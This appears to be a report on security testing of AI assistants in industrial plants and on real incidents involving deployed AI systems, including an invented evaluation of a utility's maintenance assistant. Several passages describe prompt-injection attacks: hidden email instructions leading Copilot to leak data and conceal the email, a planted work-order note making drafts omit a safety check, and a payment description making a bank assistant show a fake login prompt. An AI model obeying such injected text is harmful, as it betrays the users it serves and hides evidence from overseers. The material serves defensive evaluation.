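The joint guidance on AI in operational technology is voluntary. Several security companies that contributed to it, including Darktrace, Fortinet and Nozomi Networks, would benefit if owners bought more monitoring. Its main advice is still practical and doesn't depend on any one product. CISA and its partners also admit that current AI standards suit office environments better than industrial ones, a gap that makes their document more useful.

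Evaluators can examine some of the advice, such as securing commitment from senior management, only in interviews. They can test the parts in the table.

| Advice | Test of the utility's assistant | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Push data out of the plant, and give the AI no lasting access inwards | Try to connect from the assistant's side to a replica of the plant network, then compare the firewall rules with the live ones | Any connection succeeds, or a live rule would allow one |
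| Log inputs and outputs, and give the AI its own identity in the logs | Pick 20 old orders and trace each line to its source | Nobody can tell what the AI wrote and what the engineer changed |
| Know how often the AI misses faults or raises false alarms | Replay old logs with known faults and with none | The rates are worse than the utility claims, or it has never measured them |
| Set thresholds for returning to non-AI methods | Feed the replica poor model output | The assistant carries on past the threshold |
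| Let the owner disable AI features | Switch them off on the replica | Another function stops working, or only the supplier can do it |
| Teach staff to check the AI against other sensors | Give engineers a draft that conflicts with a temperature reading | They approve it without looking at the reading |

The agencies recommend that owners test the AI first in simple simulations, then on realistic systems with real control hardware, and put it into production only after enough testing elsewhere. They also recommend regular red teaming but set no interval or pass mark, so the utility and its evaluators have to agree on both.

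### Evidence from testbeds

The best-known testbed for attacks on water systems is SWaT, a small working water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Goh, Adepu and colleagues ran it for 11 days in an experiment published in 2016. It ran normally for the first seven days. During the last four, the researchers carried out 36 attacks, many of which replaced true sensor readings with false ones, and recorded the behaviour of 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves).

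Other researchers used the recordings to test AI that detects attacks. In 2017, Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues trained a neural network on data from the normal days. About 98% of its alarms on the attack days were correct, but it missed roughly a third of the readings taken during attacks, so an operator could not assume that the absence of an alarm meant there was no attack.

Later researchers, including Kravchik and Shabtai, noticed that some sensors in the recordings behaved differently during the last four days than in the first week, even when there was no attack. If normal behaviour can shift within one testbed in 11 days, a detector that does well on a replica will need to be checked again on the real plant, and again after a change of season.

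Simulated testbeds are cheaper and easier to copy. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) describes SIMPLE-ICS, which simulates an industrial network and replays campaigns modelled on well-known attacks. Its designers checked the network traffic, communication protocols and attack scenarios, and found that traffic and process behaviour were highly realistic. This was their assessment of their own work, and even a realistic simulation of a factory may differ from a particular substation in ways that matter.

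Two other projects from 2026 test AI as the attacker. Earlier benchmarks overwhelmingly covered ordinary computing, so *CritBench* (2026) gives AI agents security tasks in digital substations, with tools for the specialised protocols used there. *PLCBench* (2026) lets agents attack real programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that read sensors and operate machinery. It tests whether access to a controller leads to sustained physical effects. An agent can break into a controller without causing damage, because the process may correct itself or a safety system may step in. The utility's testers could use either project to choose an AI agent for attacks on a replica. Neither project measures how easily an assistant that reads maintenance notes can be fooled.

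Some questions can be answered only by testing equipment that the owner is willing to lose. In 2007 researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by opening and closing its breakers out of step with the grid. The same physics applies to other generators, but the danger at a given plant depends on its protective relays, which may block such a sequence. The experiment gives the utility a reason to check both the steps in every draft and their order.

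### An evaluation of the utility's assistant

Suppose the utility hires an outside team to evaluate the assistant. The team includes a control engineer, and one of the utility's operators joins it, as Stouffer and colleagues advise. The results here are invented.

**Document review.** The evaluators read the network diagrams, supplier contract, emergency procedures and equipment list. They use CISA's example classifications for electricity and water companies to see what the equipment list has left out. They find that the contract allows the supplier to replace the model without notice.

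**Passive observation.** For two weeks, the evaluators record a copy of the traffic around the assistant without sending anything themselves. They see no readings from three of the 41 sensors. Those feeds stopped in August, and the assistant has since treated the missing readings as if they meant there were no warnings. No attacker was involved, but one could produce the same effect by blocking a feed. This method can't detect a connection that nobody uses during the two weeks.

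Attack tests use a replica that has the same model version, prompts, permissions and order software as the live system. Spare controllers run a simulated substation.

| Test | What the testers do | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sensor data | Hide a failing cooling pump behind false vibration readings: a sudden jump, a slow drift or a replay of old normal data, 20 runs each | The assistant reports a problem in 19 runs with the jump, 11 with the drift and none with the replay | Compare vibration with temperature and motor current from separate sensors |
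| Injected text in work orders | Plant a contractor's note meant to make the assistant omit a safety check, 60 runs, plus 20 runs without the note | Nine drafts omit the check. None do without the note | An ordinary program compares each draft with the required steps and their order |
| Excessive permissions | Send requests directly to the order software under the assistant's account | The account can edit an order after an engineer has approved it | Any edit cancels the approval |
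| Loss of the model service | Cut the connection to the supplier, then restore it with long delays | The screen keeps showing old drafts with no warning | Show each draft's age and block approval of old ones |

The permission flaw is the worst of these because it makes the engineer's approval worthless, and an attacker who has the account doesn't need to fool the model. The replay result requires a different kind of repair from the others because the false readings look exactly like those from a healthy pump, so a better model reading the same sensor would miss them too.

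The evaluators also give 12 engineers 20 drafts each, away from the live network, with two dangerous errors in every set. The engineers catch 17 of the 24 errors. Because they know it is an exercise, they are probably more careful than usual, so the utility should not expect them to do better on a real night shift.

**Limited checks on the live plant.** The evaluators wait until one substation is out of service for planned maintenance. A control engineer stands by with authority to stop the work. Without running a scan, the evaluators compare the live settings with the replica's and find a firewall rule that would let the assistant's side open a connection into the plant. Passive observation could not have revealed the rule because nothing had used it, and the replica lacked it because its builders had worked from the diagrams. With the engineer's agreement, the evaluators make one harmless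 connection attempt to confirm the flaw. The utility removes the rule, and the engineers test the substation's normal functions before they reconnect it.

**Manual fallback.** On a quiet weekday, with an extra engineer on duty, the utility switches the assistant off for a shift. Orders take 25 minutes instead of 10, and a second engineer has to correct one. The two newest engineers have never written an order without the assistant. The joint guidance warns of this loss of skill. One shift can't show what happens after a week, when a backlog of maintenance builds up, so the utility plans a longer exercise and a night shift.

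Grid operators already practise something similar. MRO's *Initial Performance of Recurring CIP Standard Requirements* lists a requirement to exercise recovery plans at least every 36 months, in an environment that represents the live system, unless a real recovery has occurred. The purpose is to restore failed systems, though, so a company could pass even if its staff had never worked a day without AI.

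### How far a replica's results apply to the plant

NERC's rule that companies must record the differences between test and live environments is worth adopting even where it does not apply. Evaluators can attach the relevant differences to each finding. The permission flaw should exist in the live plant if the order software and its settings are the same, and an engineer can confirm that by reading the settings. The rate of nine bad drafts in 60 is a fair estimate for similar notes as long as the model and prompts stay the same.

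The sensor results transfer less well to real equipment. A simulated pump vibrates more smoothly than a real one with worn bearings, so the slow drift might be harder to spot in real data, or the assistant might raise so many false alarms that engineers stop reading them. The utility can make the test more realistic by replaying its own recordings of pumps that later failed. Delays and overloads are also hard to reproduce, because they depend on the age and number of the real devices.

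A flaw found on the replica should be repaired unless someone shows that the plant does not have it. A test that finds no flaws is less reliable evidence about the plant, as the firewall rule showed.

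## Reports of security failures in deployed AI systems

Testers work within an agreed scope, usually for a few weeks and often on a replica of the system. Failures in deployed systems show what happened outside those limits, and an evaluator can ask what kind of check would have found each weakness and why it might have been missed. Researchers' demonstrations need to be considered separately from criminal attacks because researchers usually stop after proving a flaw, so their reports describe what an attacker could have done rather than an actual attack.

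### Flaws that researchers demonstrated

In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found a way to steal an organisation's data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's email and files. The attacker only had to send the employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could read the email, follow the instructions and send internal data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how three safeguards failed in turn: one against injected instructions, one against outside links in answers, and one against connections to unapproved sites.

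Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May. The flaw became public on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Aim rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, and that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it and customers did not need to do anything. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind because the product was in commercial use, though there is no known victim. A customer would have trouble independently confirming that the flaw had not been exploited, because the hidden instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email.

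In 2026 Microsoft published records of more flaws that could cause Copilot to disclose information. *CVE-2026-42824* describes one as command injection, the same general type as EchoLeak. *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* describes another. Customers again did not need to install anything.

In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test that their company, Blue41, ran on the assistant of bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a payment of €0.02 with instructions hidden in its description. When the recipient asked about recent transactions, the assistant in the bank's own app displayed a fake request to log in again. Bunq had filters against prompt injection, but the description looked too much like ordinary payment text to trigger them. Blue41 suggested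 withholding payment descriptions from the model when it doesn't need them and restricting which links the assistant can show. It then checked with bunq that the fixes worked.

In July, researchers at Positive Security tried a new assistant at their company's bank, which they do not name. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) reports that the bank's website ran program code that appeared in the assistant's answers, an old type of web flaw that the researchers found within two minutes. An attacker could have taken over a customer's banking session, and only the second login factor would then have stopped them from emptying the account. The researchers' demonstration retrieved only their own email address.

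The researchers reported the flaw to the bank on 13 July. The bank replied two days later, after a reminder, and fixed the flaw that afternoon. It had first classified the flaw as one that customers could use only against themselves, although the researchers had already shown that a stranger's invoice could carry the attack if a customer uploaded it. Their second demonstration, which used payment references, is weaker evidence because they repeated some of the attacker's instructions in the customer's own question. They also limited their attempts because they were working on a live banking system.

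In the most disputed demonstration, on 28 February 2026, an AI agent built by the start-up CodeWall found a way into the database of Lilli, the internal assistant of the consultancy McKinsey. The Stack reported that 22 of Lilli's interfaces required no login and that one of them had a SQL injection flaw. CodeWall's founder said the break-in took two hours and $20 of computing.

According to NHIMG, CodeWall says it emailed McKinsey on 1 March, and that McKinsey closed the open interfaces and took a development system offline the next day. CodeWall also says it could have rewritten Lilli's prompts, but does not say it did. McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it "within hours". McKinsey investigated with an outside forensics firm and found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data.

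The amount of data CodeWall read is unclear. The Stack reports more than 46 million chat logs and 728,000 private files. But BeyondMachines notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and that the figures may count database rows rather than records CodeWall retrieved. CodeWall and McKinsey each have an interest in their own version, since CodeWall sells its agent's skills and McKinsey sells advice to clients who expect confidentiality. Both agree that the vulnerability was real, so evaluators can still use the case to learn what a test should have covered.

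### Criminal attacks

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Businesses connect it to their customer databases with access tokens, which let one program use another without a password. In August 2025 attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy large amounts of data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, which hosts such databases. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's threat analysts, dates the theft from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

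On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. Salesloft at first indicated that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. On 28 August Larsen and colleagues corrected this, reporting that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. A company that stopped investigating after the first statement could have missed a theft. The tokens already gave the attackers the agent's access, so they did not need to manipulate the model.

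In March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the main public store for Python software. LiteLLM gives developers access to hundreds of AI models through a single gateway. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious code was designed to collect passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets and send them to the attackers. The company believes the attack began with the compromise of Trivy, a security scanner it used when preparing new releases. Customers who used the official LiteLLM container image (a ready-made installation) were unaffected, because the image specifies the exact version of each component.

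FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says that FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. A bug in the malicious code made computers crash. Trend Micro described this as lucky, since the attack might otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Accounts differ on how long the compromised versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC on 24 March, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* says PyPI did not block them until 13:38, almost three hours later. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed the software before 16:00. An affected company should use the longest of these periods when deciding which keys to replace, because replacing a key unnecessarily does far less harm than leaving a stolen one in use.

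LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, hired the security firm Mandiant and compared earlier releases with their source code. On 30 March it released a clean version through a new process with isolated environments.

LiteLLM had a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, both obtained through Delve, the start-up accused of fabricating audit evidence, which it denies. LiteLLM's chief executive has since announced that LiteLLM is recertifying with another company and looking for independent auditors (Dholakia, in *LiteLLM + Vanta*). The attack does not prove that the original audits were bad. An honest auditor could have asked who could publish a release and whether the scanner ran close to the publishing credentials. But auditors usually sample past records, and those could have looked normal until the scanner was compromised. This is an inference, since nobody has published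 the auditors' working papers.

The clearest case of harm through an AI assistant's own powers involves Meta's support assistant, which could help people who were locked out of Instagram. From 17 April 2026, criminals used it to take over other people's accounts, according to the breach notice described in Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. The Decoder reported that the recovery tool behind the assistant sent password reset links to email addresses it had not verified. The stolen accounts included the Obama White House account, and criminals reportedly sold some of them, according to SecurityWeek.

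Meta discovered the abuse on 31 May, the day instructions spread on Telegram. It disabled the assistant, cancelled the links and made affected users reset their passwords. The hackers said the method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication (Krebs on Security, 2026), so a control outside the assistant seems to have protected those users.

### Which evaluation might have found the weakness

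The last two columns of the table are inferences from the published accounts, not findings by investigators.

| System | Weakness | Certificates | Evaluation most likely to find it | Why it might still miss the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Indirect prompt injection and gaps in the filters on answers | Not known | Penetration test with time to adapt the attacks | The filters stop standard attacks, and a customer may lack permission to attack the supplier's service |
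| Bunq's assistant | Indirect prompt injection through payment descriptions | Not known | Penetration test of every field that outsiders can fill in | Testers treat the bank's own payment records as trustworthy |
| Unnamed bank's assistant | Website runs code from the assistant's answers | Not known | Ordinary web penetration test that includes the assistant | The last test took place before the assistant was added, or staff think only the attacker is at risk |
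| Lilli | Missing login checks and SQL injection | Not known | Vulnerability scan or ordinary penetration test | The open interfaces are not on the list of systems to test |
| Drift | Stolen tokens with wide access | Not known | Customer's review of the supplier, and monitoring of large exports | The review relies on the supplier's audit report, and the exports come from an approved application |
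| LiteLLM | Malicious versions of trusted software | SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 | Audit of the release process, and customers' checks on updates | Records look normal until the day of the attack |
| Meta's support assistant | Recovery tool accepts unverified addresses | Not known | Penetration test of the tool's permissions, and monitoring of resets | Testers talk to the assistant but never try to recover an account they do not own |

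An ordinary test could have found several of these weaknesses. SQL injection is decades old, and researchers found the flaw in the unnamed bank's website in two minutes. Even so, someone may have tested these systems. A tester whose scope was limited to Lilli's chat window could have worked carefully and never learned of the 22 open interfaces. The right test also looks more obvious in hindsight. Before January 2025, a tester of Copilot would have had to choose between hundreds of plausible attacks.

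Monitoring might have limited the harm in two of the criminal cases. Meta's tool sent reset links to unverified addresses for 44 days. A daily count of account recoveries that used a new address might have revealed this within the first week or two, unless the attackers began slowly. Monitoring was harder for Drift's customers, because a chat agent connected to a customer database normally reads a lot of data. They could still have limited how much it could export in an hour.

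The Drift and LiteLLM cases give the bank reason to evaluate more than its own agent. Even a perfect test of the agent would not have revealed that somebody had stolen a supplier's tokens. The bank can reduce the damage by giving each connected service as little access as possible, making tokens expire quickly, and delaying new software versions until it has checked them. An evaluator can test all three measures without access to the supplier.

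### Why incidents are a poor basis for failure rates

None of the three criminal attacks is reported to have used indirect prompt injection, which EchoLeak and the bunq demonstration depended on. This fits OWASP's low count of prompt injection incidents, but the comparison is weak evidence because criminals do not publish their methods and victims may never learn them. If EchoLeak had been used against a company, its employees would probably have seen only a normal answer, whereas using a stolen token leaves a login record.

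Whether a security failure is discovered depends partly on the attackers' mistakes, so reports probably miss quieter attackers. Better-written malicious code could have stayed in LiteLLM for days, and the people who hijacked Instagram accounts drew attention to themselves by defacing famous ones.

Security firms choose which of their findings to publish, and usually need the client's consent. They have commercial reasons to publish findings that involve a famous target, a surprising method and a successful repair. In one account of the bunq test, Blue41 identifies the bank only as "a leading European bank", so a reader who did not compare the texts could count one incident as two.

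Incident databases can add errors of their own. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* qualifies CodeWall's claims about the Lilli case with "reportedly" and "allegedly". The OECD's entry, *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026), which is marked as AI-generated, states that "no client data was compromised", but McKinsey had claimed only that it found no evidence that client data was compromised. The entry also refers to 728,000 file names, whereas The Stack reported 728,000 files, which would reveal far more than their names.

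A more basic problem is that these sources leave out systems that passed a test and stayed safe. Suppose ten AI systems suffer a breach and eight of them had a security certificate. If 900 of the 1,000 systems in use were certified, then 0.9% of the certified systems suffered a breach (8 of 900), compared with 2% of the others (2 of 100). If only 500 were certified, the certified systems would have the higher rate, at 1.6% compared with 0.4%. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many systems are in use and which checks they had. Even then, certified companies might differ in other ways, such as being larger, attracting more attackers or being better at noticing a breach.

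The utility learns even less from this record, because none of the cases involves an AI system that runs or advises a power or water plant. In August 2026 the NSA, the FBI and other American agencies warned that attackers had used AI-written scripts to prepare attacks on Siemens industrial controllers (Greig (2026), *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). That threat is serious for a utility, but it involves attackers using AI, not a failure of the utility's own assistant. The record may contain no such failure because these assistants are safe, because few utilities use them, or because failures have stayed private.

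### What reporting rules could add

Mandatory reporting reveals cases that no security firm would advertise. On 5 May 2026, Community Bank in Pennsylvania learned that customer information had gone into an AI application it had not authorised. Its parent company, CB Financial Services, disclosed this to investors under a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule. According to Pape (2026), in *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach*, an employee had uploaded the data, and the bank says it contacted the application's vendor before a model could train on them. No attacker was involved. A penetration test of the bank's approved systems would have missed the upload because the application was not an approved system. A check on what data leaves the bank's computers would have been more likely to detect it.

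The SEC rule gives a company four business days to disclose a material incident. The period starts when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it detects the incident, as the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor points out. The rule also applies only to companies that report to the SEC, and an incident can be serious for a few hundred customers without being important to investors.

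The first firm public figures for the Meta case came from notices required by state breach laws. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) says that Meta reported the breach to Maine and Vermont on 5 June, five days after discovering it. The number is uncertain because SecurityWeek described the accounts as potentially affected, the publication this week in security reported that Meta had notified "at least" 20,225 people, and ClaimDepot counted only people in the United States. Breach notices exist mainly to warn victims, so a company has little reason to explain in them which tests it had run.

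In Europe, DORA and NIS2 already require financial firms and larger utilities to report major incidents to authorities, including the likely cause. The public normally sees little of this. For evaluators, the most useful addition would be a few standard questions:

- Which model version, tools and permissions did the system have?
- Did the attacker manipulate the model, use a stolen account or exploit ordinary software?
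- Who noticed the failure, and how long after it began?
- When did anyone last audit or test the part that failed, and was it in scope?
- Did the last evaluator report the weakness, and had the company repaired it?

The answers to the last two questions would show whether evaluators missed a weakness, nobody had asked them to look for it, or the company knew about it and didn't fix it. Each case calls for a different remedy. Reports should also cover near misses such as EchoLeak, because otherwise the record will include only the flaws that criminals found first.

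Companies have reasons to resist answering. Admitting that they ignored a finding could help customers who sue, and describing a flaw in detail could help attackers before other companies have fixed the same flaw. Authorities could therefore collect the answers in confidence, publish totals for each type of weakness, and release the details after repairs. They could also ask every supervised bank once a year how many AI agents it runs and which evaluations each has had. They could then compare breach rates for tested and untested agents, although the rates would still exclude undetected breaches.
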